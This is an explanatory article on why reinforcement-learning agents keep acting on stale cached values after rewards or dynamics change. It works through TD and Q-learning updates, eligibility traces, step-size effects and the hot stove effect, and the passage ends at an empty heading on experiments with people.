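# Stale cached values after the environment or reward changes

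## What a cached value is and how it goes out of date

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which may be a computer program, a robot or an animal, tries things and comes to favour those that bring more reward. Many such agents store an estimate of how much future reward each situation or action leads to, and look it up when they have to choose. This stored estimate is called a cached value. Looking it up is much quicker than working out afresh where every option leads, but in the simplest agents the estimate changes only when the agent returns to the situation it describes. If the rewards or the layout of the environment change in the meantime, the cached value becomes stale, meaning that it was right, or was the best available estimate, before the change and has not been corrected since.

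An agent that acts on stale values may ignore a better option indefinitely, or keep heading for a reward it has already seen removed. Psychologists have studied such behaviour in rats and people for decades. Engineers run into it when a controller was trained on a machine with new parts and those parts have since worn down.

### States, rewards and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes learning as a loop. At each step the agent is in some state, which is the information it has about its surroundings, such as a square on a board, the joint angles of a robot arm, or a room in a maze. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The dynamics of the environment are the rules for which state follows which action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives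 the probability of each possible action in every state.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, and the usual measure of "the long run" is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts for 10 if it comes on the next move and about 3.9 if it comes on the tenth. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, later rewards count for more. If the task always ends after a limited number of moves, $\gamma$ can be 1.

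The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that may happen while the agent follows policy $\pi$. An action value, $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. A state can have a high value even if it gives no reward, such as an empty corridor that leads to food. The agent receives rewards directly from the environment but has to estimate values from its past experience, so its values can be wrong even when it receives every reward correctly.

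### How an agent learns values

The return has a convenient property: it equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step on. An agent can therefore improve its estimate for one state by using its estimate for the state that comes after, without waiting to see how things end. This is the temporal-difference (TD) update:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,\big]$$

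$V(S_t)$ is the cached value of the state the agent has just left, and $V(S_{t+1})$ is the cached value of the state it has just entered. The expression in brackets is the TD error, which is the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state) minus the old one. The step size $\alpha$ (alpha), which is above 0 and at most 1, sets the fraction of this error that the agent adds to the cached value. Suppose a state has a cached value of 3, the agent receives a reward of 1 on leaving it, and the next state has a cached value of 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate is 4.6 and the error is 1.6. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cached value then moves from 3 to 3.16.

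To choose between actions an agent needs action values, and the best-known method for learning them is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\,\big]$$

$Q(S_t,A_t)$ is the cached value of the action $A_t$ that the agent just took in state $S_t$. The "max" term is the highest cached value of any action available in the next state. The agent therefore learns the value of each action assuming it will choose the best actions afterwards, even if it sometimes acts at random to explore.

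Both formulas update only the table entry for the state the agent has just visited or the action it has just taken. Sutton and Barto note that Q-learning reaches the correct values only if all state-action pairs continue to receive updates, and the policy determines which pairs do. Once an agent settles on a route, it stops updating the values off that route. This does little harm while nothing changes, because the old values remain as accurate as they were, but it does much more harm after a change.

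Larger agents store their values in a neural network instead of a table. Updating the value of one state changes the network's weights, which also changes its output for other states, sometimes usefully and sometimes not. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, identify two resulting problems for agents in changing environments. First, old information remains in the network's weights or in the replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agent keeps learning from. Second, the agent has no information about states it has never visited, so the network can output almost any number for them. Only the first problem makes a value stale in the sense used here, because an arbitrary number for an unseen state was never right.

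The simplest setting in which to study all this has only one state. It is the bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, where the learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", though a doctor who picks among untested treatments for one patient after another faces the same problem. With no next state to look ahead to, the update shrinks to

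$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big[\,R - Q(a)\,\big]$$

The step size $\alpha$ affects how quickly a cached value adjusts to a change. If the learner sets $\alpha$ to 1 divided by the number of times it has tried the option, $Q(a)$ is the plain average of all the option's rewards, and old evidence weighs as much as new. Suppose an option gave a reward of 4 on each of a hundred tries and now gives 1. The next try lowers the plain average only to about 3.97, while a constant $\alpha$ of 0.1 lowers the value to 3.7. Sutton and Barto recommend a constant step size for changing problems because it makes the weight of each past reward fade. That weight fades only with further tries, so an option the learner has stopped trying keeps its last value no matter how much time passes.

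### Agents with and without a model

All the updates described so far are for model-free agents. A model-free agent acts on cached values, or on a learned policy that links each state directly to an action, and has no model of what follows from each action. A model-based agent learns what follows from each action and what reward it brings, and computes values from that model when it needs them. Planning is using a model to work out a course of action before taking it.

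Neither design is always better. Model-free methods usually need more experience, while model-based methods need more computation when choosing an action, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023). A model must also be reasonably accurate to be useful, and in some problems building one is the main difficulty. But model-based methods can, in principle, adapt quickly to change. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes the ideal case, in which each new observation updates the model and the agent reasons through the possible futures again before it acts, so a single observation can change its behaviour everywhere at once. Real systems can fall well short of this ideal even with a model. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known deep learning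 agents with learned models, adapted poorly to changes in a small part of their environment.

### A start room and two arms

In a small example, an agent starts in a room with two doors. Behind each door is an arm, a row of rooms that the agent can only move forwards through, and the end of either arm is five moves from the start room. The left end gives a reward of 4, the right end gives 2, and all other rewards are 0. Reaching an end finishes the run, and the next run begins in the start room. The example simplifies a test by van Seijen and colleagues, which uses the same rewards and has a one-way passage near one of the ends. Because the arms are equally long, discounting would shrink their values by the same factor without changing their order, so $\gamma$ can be 1.

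Suppose the agent has tried both arms often enough for its cached values to settle. The left door and the move onward from each of the four rooms behind it then all have a value of 4. The corresponding values on the right are all 2. Apart from occasional exploratory runs, the agent correctly goes left every time.

Now the payoff at the left end drops from 4 to 1. The best run becomes the one to the right, worth 2, and all five cached values along the left arm are 3 too high. This is a local change, meaning a change to reward or dynamics in a small part of the environment that alters the best action in most of it. This toy example has only one real choice to get wrong, but in a large environment with many starting points, changing a single payoff could reverse the best direction almost everywhere.

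### Whether the agent has observed the change

What a learner could be expected to do next depends on what it has observed since the drop.

Suppose first that the reward at the left end dropped between two runs, and the agent has not been there since. Its value of 4 for the left door is stale, but no learner could know this, because the agent's experience all fits a world in which the left end still gives a reward of 4. A model-based agent has the same problem, because its model also contains a 4. Sutton and Barto list unobserved changes in the environment among the ordinary ways a model comes to be wrong, along with too few samples and faulty generalization. Going left on the next run is the best choice given the evidence. The agent can handle an unobserved change only by going to look, or by allowing in advance for the chance that old information is out of date.

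Suppose instead that an experimenter places the agent in the last room of the left arm and lets it make the final move, for which it receives a reward of 1. The TD update lowers the cached value of that move, and the run ends. The next run begins in the start room, where the left door still has its cached value of 4 because the agent has not passed through it since the reward dropped. A model-free agent therefore goes left again, even though it has now experienced both facts it needs to choose correctly, that the left door leads to the left end and that the left end gives a reward of 1. It encountered these facts on different occasions and keeps no record that would let it combine them, so the change it observed has not propagated to the value of the left door.

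Sutton and Barto make the same point with a rat that has learned a maze with four goal boxes, the best of which pays 4. An experimenter then places the rat directly in that box, which now pays only 1. If the rat has a model of the maze, it will use planning to choose the box that pays 3 on its next run, without first walking the old route again. If it relies on cached action values, it has to run the maze again, possibly many times, before its choices at the start change. The test by van Seijen and colleagues creates the same situation. After the payoff drops, they train the agent only in the area beyond the one-way passage, so it learns the new payoff thoroughly but learns nothing new about the rest of the environment.

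An agent that walks left after the drop may not have observed the change, or it may have observed the change but not propagated it to its other cached values. Both cases produce the same behaviour, so telling them apart requires a record of where the agent has been since the change. More planning doesn't help an agent that hasn't observed the change; it needs to visit the left end. An agent that has observed the change can propagate it by planning, and another trip to the left end would be a slower and more wasteful way to do so.

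### What changed, and in which direction

The drop at the left end is a change of reward, but the environment's dynamics can also change. If both ends kept their payoffs but a builder re-hung the last doors so that the left arm led to the 2 and the right arm to the 4, the agent's cached values would be stale in much the same way. Störck and colleagues, who are interested in industrial machines, give wear and temperature as typical causes of changed dynamics. They note that wear is often local, as when some carts in a transport system with many independent carts wear much faster than others. Their test environments include both kinds of change, with a car whose engine weakens during training and a lunar lander for which the better of two landing pads switches.

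An agent with cached values can't distinguish a changed route from a changed reward, because a cached value combines the two into one number. A model-based agent stores them separately and can correct either one. One approach in between is the successor representation, which stores how often each state tends to lead to each other state under the agent's current habits, and multiplies those expected visits by the current rewards. A learner of this type can respond quickly to a changed reward, unless its old habits rarely took it to the place that is now rewarding, but it is slow to register a changed route. People seem to learn partly in this way. *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews experiments in which participants adjusted to both kinds of change but did significantly better when the reward had changed.

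An agent usually corrects a cached value more easily when it is too high than when it is too low. If the value is too high, like the 4 on the left door, the agent tends to choose that option, collect the disappointing payoff and begin to correct the value, though this may take many runs. If the value is too low, the agent tends to avoid the option and so doesn't collect the data it needs to correct the value. This is the problem of avoided options. For example, if the right end had risen from 2 to 10 while the agent was going left for 4, the cached 2 would keep it from going right and discovering the change. Sutton and Barto report the same asymmetry for agents that plan with a learned model. Such an agent soon discovers that an expected reward has gone, but it can miss an improvement off its usual path for a long time, or for good.

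However, a state's high value corrects itself only if the agent returns to that state. Störck and colleagues found that overestimates seemed to be a particular problem in changing environments, and they were concerned about states their agents no longer visited.

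## How a changed reward works its way back through learned values

A model-free agent that keeps returning to a changed reward eventually corrects its cached values, but the correction spreads backwards from the reward over many visits. In the two-arm example, the reward at the left end has dropped from 4 to 1. The agent goes left on every run until the cached value of the left door falls below 2, the value of the right door.

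### One room per walk at most

It helps to write the TD update as a weighted average, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. The new cached value is $1-\alpha$ times the old one plus $\alpha$ times the fresh estimate. Number the five cached values of the left arm by their distance from the payoff, so that $V_1$ belongs to the last room, where the next move earns the reward, and $V_5$ belongs to the left door. With no discounting, one walk down the arm changes them as follows:

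$$V_1 \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V_1 + \alpha\cdot 1 \qquad\qquad V_d \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V_d + \alpha V_{d-1}\quad (d = 2,\dots,5)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, on the first walk after the drop, the agent goes through the left door, receives nothing, and enters a room with a cached value of 4. This is what it expected, so it updates nothing. The same happens in the next three rooms. In the last room the reward is lower than expected, and $V_1$ falls from 4 to 3.7. On the second walk $V_2$ falls for the first time, to 3.97. The left door's value first changes on the fifth walk, when it falls by 0.00003. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this as the weakness of the one-step method, which carries reward information back only one step at a time.

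Every value in the arm starts out 3 too high, so it is easier to follow the share of that error which remains. Write $e_d(m)$ for the share remaining in $V_d$ after $m$ walks. Subtracting the true value of 1 from both sides of the updates gives

$$e_d(m+1) = (1-\alpha)\,e_d(m) + \alpha\,e_{d-1}(m), \qquad e_d(0)=1, \qquad e_0(m)=0$$

The term $e_0$ stands for the payoff itself, which the agent observes directly and so has no error.

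The same recursion describes a game of chance. Imagine $m+1$ tries, each of which succeeds with probability $\alpha$, and ask how likely it is to get fewer than $d$ successes. If one particular try fails (probability $1-\alpha$), the other $m$ tries must still bring fewer than $d$ successes. If it succeeds (probability $\alpha$), the others must bring fewer than $d-1$. With no tries at all, fewer than $d$ successes is certain for any $d$ of 1 or more, and fewer than zero successes is always impossible. The starting values and the rule both match, so the two quantities are equal:

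$$e_d(m) = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{m}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{m-k}$$

After $m$ walks, the share of the old error that remains $d$ moves before the reward is the probability of fewer than $d$ successes in $m$ tries, each with success probability $\alpha$. One success takes $1/\alpha$ tries on average, so the correction takes about $d/\alpha$ walks to travel $d$ moves back. For the left door, that is around 50 walks.

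### Fifty-six walks

The agent switches to going right when the left door's value drops below 2, which happens once less than a third of the original error of 3 is left. After 55 walks, the share left is 0.345 and the door's value is 2.035. After 56 walks, the share is 0.329 and the value is 1.988, so the agent goes right for the first time on the 57th run.

| Walks since the drop | Left door | First room | Second room | Third room | Last room |
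|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 3.96 | 3.79 | 3.21 | 2.05 |
| 20 | 3.87 | 3.60 | 3.03 | 2.18 | 1.36 |
| 40 | 2.89 | 2.27 | 1.67 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| 56 | 1.99 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

By the time the agent acts on the change, the last room's value has been almost exactly right for some time. The TD error also moves backwards. On the first walk it is −3 at the end of the arm and 0 everywhere else. The error at the left door is largest in size around the fortieth walk, at about −0.6, when the error at the end has shrunk to less than 0.05. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* shows the same backward drift in a simulated agent learning a route for the first time, and compares it with recordings of dopamine activity in animals.

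The number of walks needed grows fairly regularly with the length of the arm. An arm of ten moves would take 110 walks instead of 56. The agent also switches sooner when the alternative is closer in value. If the right end gave a reward of 3, the agent would switch after the left door's value had lost only a third of its error, which would take 39 walks.

After the agent switches to the right arm, the left door's value stays at 1.988, although its true value is 1. The agent corrects that value only while the left door looks best, so it tends to settle just below the value of the alternative. This error doesn't reduce the agent's reward while the right end gives a reward of 2. But if that reward later dropped to 1.5, the right door's value would eventually fall below 1.988, and the agent would go back to the left and collect 1 when it could have had 1.5.

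Theorems about TD learning do not rule out stale values that persist. *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that with a constant step size and a fixed policy, the error in the learned values shrinks geometrically over all the states and actions that the policy can reach, which excludes the left arm if the agent always goes right.

The formula also shows that observing the change thoroughly in one place helps little. Suppose an experimenter puts the agent in the last room repeatedly until $V_1$ is exactly 1, as in the test by van Seijen and colleagues, and then lets it begin from the start room. The correction now has to travel four moves instead of five, and the left door falls below 2 on the 45th walk. The local experience saves 11 walks, whereas planning could save all 56.

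### Learning from whole returns, and eligibility traces

The Monte Carlo method waits until the run is over, adds up the reward received, and moves the value of every state visited towards that total. It doesn't need to pass a correction from room to room, because the final outcome updates every room's value directly. In the left arm, each walk moves each of the five values a tenth of the way towards 1, so after $m$ walks each has $0.9^m$ of its error left. The left door's value is 2.05 after ten walks and 1.94 after eleven, so it takes 11 walks to fall below 2, compared with 56 for the one-step method.

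In a random environment, whole returns vary more than one-step estimates, a drawback that doesn't appear in the example because nothing in it is random. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a paper on learning from rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them, derives the variance of both. The one-step estimate varies only with the next reward and the next state, while a whole return also varies with everything random that happens afterwards. On a long, unpredictable route, the agent therefore has to average many runs before it can tell a real drop in payoff from bad luck.

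Eligibility traces are the middle way. The agent gives each action it takes a number, the trace, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ on each later move, where $\lambda$ (lambda) is a setting between 0 and 1. Whenever a TD error occurs, the agent corrects the values of all recent actions, each in proportion to its trace. Suppose $\lambda = 0.9$. On the first walk down the left arm after the drop, the agent gets an error of −3 in the last room. By then the left door's trace has shrunk over four moves to $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, so the left door's value falls by $0.1 \times 0.66 \times 3$, about 0.2, on that first walk.

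Another description of the same method looks at what the agent is aiming for. It could move a value towards the next reward plus the cached value after it, or towards the next two rewards plus the cached value after those, and so on up to the whole return. The target, known as the λ-return, is an average of all these, which *Eligibility Traces* describes as weighting the $n$-step version by $\lambda^{n-1}$. It also has a recursive form:

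$$G_t^{\lambda} = R_{t+1} + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)V(S_{t+1}) + \lambda G_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big]$$

The learning target is the one-step target at $\lambda = 0$ and the whole return at $\lambda = 1$. For values in between, it depends partly on the cached value of the next state, which may be stale, and partly on what happened later in the run.

The game of chance still applies with a small change. Each of the four rooms between the left door and the payoff now delays the correction with probability $1-\lambda$. The number of successes required is one plus the number of rooms that delay it. With $\lambda = 0$, all four rooms delay it, so five successes are required, as in the one-step method. With $\lambda = 1$, none do, so one success is enough.

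| λ | Left door after the first walk | Walks before the agent goes right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-step TD) | 4.00 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 3.98 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 3.88 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 3.80 | 16 |
| 1 (whole returns) | 3.70 | 11 |

Most of the gain requires a fairly high $\lambda$, and the right value depends on the length of the route. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a trace fades exponentially, by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ over $k$ moves. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and no discounting, a trace shrinks to about 0.005 after fifty moves, so on a long route the agent is nearly back to passing corrections back one move at a time.

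One could also keep the one-step rule but wait until the end of the run and update the states in reverse, so that each update uses the corrected value of the next state. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* considers this approach. In the left arm, it reduces the number of walks needed only from 56 to 52 with $\alpha = 0.1$, because each room still takes over only a tenth of its neighbour's correction. With $\alpha = 1$, it reduces the number from five to one. None of these methods corrects values in parts of the environment the agent has stopped visiting, since they all spread a correction only over the run the agent has just made.

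### What the step size, exploration and discounting change

The step size makes the largest difference. With one-step TD, the left door's value falls below 2 after 566 walks at $\alpha = 0.01$, after 56 at 0.1 and after 11 at 0.5. Below about 0.1, a step size ten times smaller means roughly ten times as many walks. Similarly, in Van Seijen and colleagues' simulated grid, cutting a model-free agent's step size to a tenth made it lose about nine times as much training before adapting.

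Even with $\alpha = 1$, the one-step method still needs five walks, one per move. As Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out, this setting also makes the agent discard everything it learned before and stop averaging over runs, so a single unlucky payoff determines its estimate. Averaging is unnecessary in the two-arm example, where every payoff is certain, but most real problems require it, and a small step size that protects against noise also makes stale values last longer.

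A step size that shrinks with experience is even worse. Suppose the agent estimates value as the plain average of all its whole returns, and had made 100 walks down the left arm before the drop. After $m$ more walks, the average is $(400 + m)/(100 + m)$, which first falls below 2 on the 201st of these walks. In general, this learner needs slightly more than twice as many walks after the drop as it made before it.

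Exploration hardly affects the time to the switch, but it determines whether and how quickly the left door's value is corrected afterwards. Suppose the agent picks a door at random on one run in ten, so that it goes left on about one run in twenty once the right door looks better. The left door's value needs 40 more walks down the arm to fall from 1.99 to within 0.1 of the truth, which takes about 800 runs. Without exploration, the agent stops going left after the switch, so the value is never corrected.

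Discounting does not affect the 56 walks, because the two arms are equally long. If the arms had different lengths, it would change when the agent switches. For example, if the right arm were eight moves long and $\gamma$ were 0.9, the payoff of 2 would be worth less than 1 at the start room. The left door's learned value would then have to fall further, and the agent would switch only after 71 walks. Switching would still be correct, because the left door's true value would be even lower.

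### Published estimates

Few papers measure how long a learner takes to re-evaluate an old policy after a reward change, rather than how long it takes to find a new one. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023) made the most direct attempt in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They wanted a monitor that could predict for an operator how long relearning would take.

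In the ideal case, the agent updates every cached value once per round. The largest change to any value in a round is then at most $1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in the round before, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Given the largest possible first change and a threshold below which the values count as settled, this ratio gives an upper limit on the number of rounds needed to settle. Real agents do not update everything once per round, so a monitor that estimates the settling time multiplies this limit by the average number of moves between two visits to the action that comes up least often.

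One example is a fictional police scheduler that sends a patrol car to the docks, the slums or the bus station for each of six hourly shifts a night, and receives a reward from 0 to 3 for the severity of the crime the car finds. Informants report that the criminals have changed their habits, and the department wants to know how long the system will take to re-evaluate its present schedule. With $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the monitor predicted 62 moves (about ten nights), but in the simulation the values settled after about 30.

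A factor of two is a decent result for a worst-case limit, but the settings are favorable, with a very large step size and a $\gamma$ so low that rewards a few shifts away hardly count. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is 0.99, and the guaranteed progress is only 1% per round. With no discounting, the factor is 1 and the formula gives no finite limit, even though the two-arm agent does converge. This is because the formula also has to cover environments in which the agent can loop forever, whereas a walk down the left arm always ends.

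The estimate also becomes infinite for any action that the policy never takes. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho exclude these actions because they do not affect the value of the policy in use. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves out the hard part of the stale-value problem, since the left door after the switch is one of these actions.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues make the stronger claim that one-step TD needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay between action and reward. Their proof concerns the size of the first correction. For a state $d$ moves from the reward, that correction is $\alpha^d$ times the reward, which gives the 0.00003 from the fifth walk in the two-arm example. This doesn't imply that the whole correction takes exponentially long, and in a one-way arm the whole correction is faster than that because later corrections are much larger than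 the first.

Their experiments point to something in between. On a grid, the agent had to accept a loss of 50 in its first two moves to earn 150 at the end of the run, and after those two moves it drifted at random. Q-learning with eligibility traces needed on average about 44,000 runs to learn this when the delay was 10 moves, and about 187,000 when it was 20. Doubling the delay multiplied the learning time by a little over four, which looks closer to quadratic than exponential growth. The grid also grew with the delay, so the delay alone may not explain the whole increase. The agents were learning from scratch and had no old value to unlearn, but the reward had to travel back in the same way.

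An agent that starts over after a change must first detect the change, which adds a delay. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, simulated a small warehouse whose average daily demand fell from 4 items to 1.8. An alarm based on the running total of rewards went off after 228 days on average when the agent followed the ordering policy it had learned. When the agent kept the warehouse full at all times, which is expensive but reveals demand quickly, the delay was 96 days. The agent reset its cached values and began to relearn only after the alarm, so these figures don't include relearning time.

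### When states share weights

The discussion so far assumes that each state's value is stored separately in a table. In a neural network, correcting one value also changes others, including those of states the agent hasn't visited since the reward or environment changed. The simplest model gives each state a few features and adds the weights of those features to get its value. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) analyses TD learning in this form. Learning adjusts the weights to reduce an average error in which each state counts according to how often the agent visits it. States it no longer visits don't count, but their values still change as the weights do.

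A small version of the two-arm example shows both the good and the bad side. Each action has up to two of three features: being in the left arm (weight 4), being in the right arm (weight 2), and being next to an end (weight 0). These weights produce the correct old values, 4 throughout the left arm and 2 throughout the right. An experimenter then places the agent in the last room on the left, where it collects 1 instead of 4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent subtracts 0.3 from the weight of each feature present, "left arm" and "next to an end".

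The left door shares the first of these features, so its value falls from 4 to 3.7 although the agent has not been near it. This change is in the right direction, and with a table it would have taken at least five walks for the door's value to start falling. But the last room on the right shares the second feature, so its value falls from 2 to 1.7 although its reward is still 2. If the experimenter repeats the visit until the last room on the left has the correct value of 1, the left door's value is 2.5 and that of the last room on the right is 0.5. The agent still goes left, and it now also undervalues a room in the right arm, which it should prefer.

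A neural network learns its features, and they keep changing during training, so it is hard to predict which unvisited states' values will change and in which direction. In general, a correction spreads to states that the network represents similarly. This can fix a stale value without a visit if the true values of those states changed together, but it can make a correct value wrong if they did not.

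## Options the agent avoids and never re-checks

In a bandit problem, no option leads to another, so trying an option changes its cached value directly. A value that is too low can still stay wrong permanently, because the learner stops trying that option. For example, an agent that keeps going left won't discover that the right arm's payoff has risen.

*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, uses restaurants as its example. People go back to the ones they like and avoid the ones where they ate badly. If a poor restaurant had a good night, they discover their mistake on the second visit. They don't return to a good restaurant that had a bad night, so that mistake goes uncorrected. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump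 on a hot one, or on a cold one.

### A risky option against a safe one

Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives +1 or −1. The learner's cached value for the risky option is the plain average of the rewards it has received from that option. It starts with the risky option and keeps choosing it until the average falls below 0, then takes the safe option from then on. The average is negative exactly when the total is, so the learner switches the first time it has received more −1s than +1s.

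Let $p$ be the chance of +1, and let $x$ be the chance that the learner's total ever falls one point below its present level. With probability $1-p$ this happens on the next try. With probability $p$ the total rises by one instead, and then it has to fall by two levels, which has probability $x^2$. So

$$x = (1-p) + p\,x^2, \qquad\text{with solutions}\quad x = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad x = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

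The smaller solution is the right one, because the chance of having quit within a given number of tries starts at 0, grows with the number of tries, and by the same equation never exceeds the smaller solution.

At even odds both solutions are 1, so every learner eventually quits an option that is exactly as good as the safe one. About 8% are still trying it after 100 tries. When learners quit, their cached value averages about −0.57, although the true value is 0.

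With a 60% chance of +1, the risky option is worth 0.2 per try and is the better choice. The formula gives 0.4/0.6, so two thirds of learners abandon it for good. 40% of all learners quit after a single try, and about half quit within three. Those who quit have an average cached value of about −0.68 for the option, and they lose an average of 0.2 on every later choice. Even with a 90% chance of +1, one learner in nine abandons the option.

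The error in this example comes from early bad luck and a rule that stops collecting evidence as soon as the evidence looks bad. The environment never changed, so the cached value was wrong from the start rather than stale. But the same rule also keeps learners from noticing a real change. Suppose the risky option wins only 40% of the time at first, so that quitting is correct, and 88% of learners quit within nine tries. If the odds then improve to 60%, these learners still avoid the option and never see the payoffs that would correct their low cached values. Those values were reasonable before the improvement and are now stale. The learners' choices look the same as those of the unlucky learners in the unchanging environment.

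Learners that use a plain average are less likely to abandon a risky option than learners that use a constant step size. With a constant step size, every learner eventually abandons the option unless it never loses. If the step size is 0.1, seven losses in a row bring the option's value below 0, even from its maximum of 1. At 60% odds of winning, a run of seven losses takes about a thousand tries on average to appear, and many learners quit well before that. A long, good record therefore gives the option no lasting protection against a short run of losses.

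### What patience costs

Denrell and March proposed that learning alone can make people and organisations seem averse to risk and resistant to change, behaviour usually explained by a taste for safety. Any process that repeats what has succeeded is biased against alternatives that look worse at first than they are. The bias is strongest against novel options and risky ones, since risky options often start badly by chance. The learner in the example above has no dislike of risk but still ends up choosing the sure thing.

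Denrell and March also found that the bias weakens when adaptation is slower, less precise or based on less reliable memory. But these conditions also make the learner stay longer with options that really are poor.

In the worked example, suppose the learner quits only when its total falls $K$ points below zero. A larger $K$ makes it less likely to abandon a good option but increases its loss on a bad one. If the option wins 60% of the time, the chance of ever quitting is $(2/3)^K$, because the total has to fall $K$ levels, one level at a time. If the option wins only 40% of the time, the learner loses 0.2 points per try on average, so it needs about $5K$ tries to reach the limit and loses $K$ points.

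| Quits at a total of | Abandons a good option (60% odds) | Average tries of a bad option (40% odds) | Average loss on the bad option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 67% | 5 | 1 |
| −2 | 44% | 10 | 2 |
| −3 | 30% | 15 | 3 |
| −5 | 13% | 25 | 5 |
| −10 | 2% | 50 | 10 |

If the learner tolerates one more point of loss before giving up on an option, it wrongly abandons good options a third less often, but it loses one more point when the option is bad. No finite limit prevents every mistake. For a learner that discounts the future, the best limit is still finite, because after enough losses the option is too unlikely to be good to justify another try. So when payoffs are fixed, even a sensible learner will sometimes permanently abandon a good option. This is harder to defend when payoffs can change, so some algorithms for changing problems force the learner to re-check options.

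### Trying an option less often

Real learners seldom avoid an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of one university but still hires a few from another when the first can't supply enough. He asks whether the bias survives when a poor impression only makes the learner try an option less often.

In his model, a learner observes $k$ payoffs from an option and takes their average, $\bar{x}_1$. It then observes $n$ more, where $n$ is at least 1 and is larger when $\bar{x}_1$ is higher. The final belief is the average of all the payoffs. The early average makes up a share $w = k/(k+n)$ of this belief, and the later payoffs, which average out at the true value $u$, make up the rest. Averaged over all possible histories, the final belief is

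$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{x}_2] = u + \mathrm{Cov}(w, \bar{x}_1)$$

The covariance between the early payoffs and their weight in the average is negative, because a good start leads to more tries, which reduce the weight of the early payoffs. The final belief is therefore too low on average for any distribution of payoffs, even though the learner only averages the payoffs it receives.

Suppose an option's true value is 0, and a learner sees two payoffs from it, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, it is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but fewer later payoffs dilute a bad start, so learners underestimate the option on average. When payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below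 the true value. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation, so at a standard deviation of 5 it is −0.705.

Denrell proves the same result for a learner that starts from a correct belief and updates it with a constant step size. In both cases the bias fades as payoffs accumulate, so a learner that tries an option rarely, rather than never, will eventually correct a value that is too low. It will also notice, though late, if the option improves.

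### Learners who weigh the evidence correctly

The averaging may be to blame. A Bayesian learner trusts two payoffs less than twelve, so it would be less certain of a belief based on a bad start. It begins with a prior, which is how likely it considers each possible value before seeing any evidence, and updates it using the rules of probability.

Denrell shows that rational learners are unbiased on average. If the options' true values average $m$, so do the learners' beliefs, no matter how earlier results affect how often they try each option. A rational learner can't expect more evidence to move its belief in a particular direction, because if it could, it would already have changed that belief.

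Yet most of these learners end up with a belief below $m$ if a good start leads to more tries. Denrell simulated learners who, as before, saw two payoffs and then either ten more or one more. The true values followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so half of the options had a negative value. But 53.4% of the learners finished with a negative belief when the payoffs had a variance of 1, and 57.7% did when the variance was 5. The beliefs still average to $m$ because the pessimists have little evidence and hold mildly negative beliefs, while the optimists have much more evidence and some of them hold strongly positive beliefs.

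This result is weaker than it may sound, because the theorem compares beliefs with the mean of all options and doesn't show that each learner is likely to be wrong about its own option by any large amount. A Bayesian learner's low belief is reasonable given its limited evidence, and the learner knows that the evidence is limited. Problems arise when it acts on the belief alone and ignores the uncertainty. A population of perfectly rational learners looks prejudiced to someone who counts their opinions without asking how much evidence each one is based on.

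### Experiments on people

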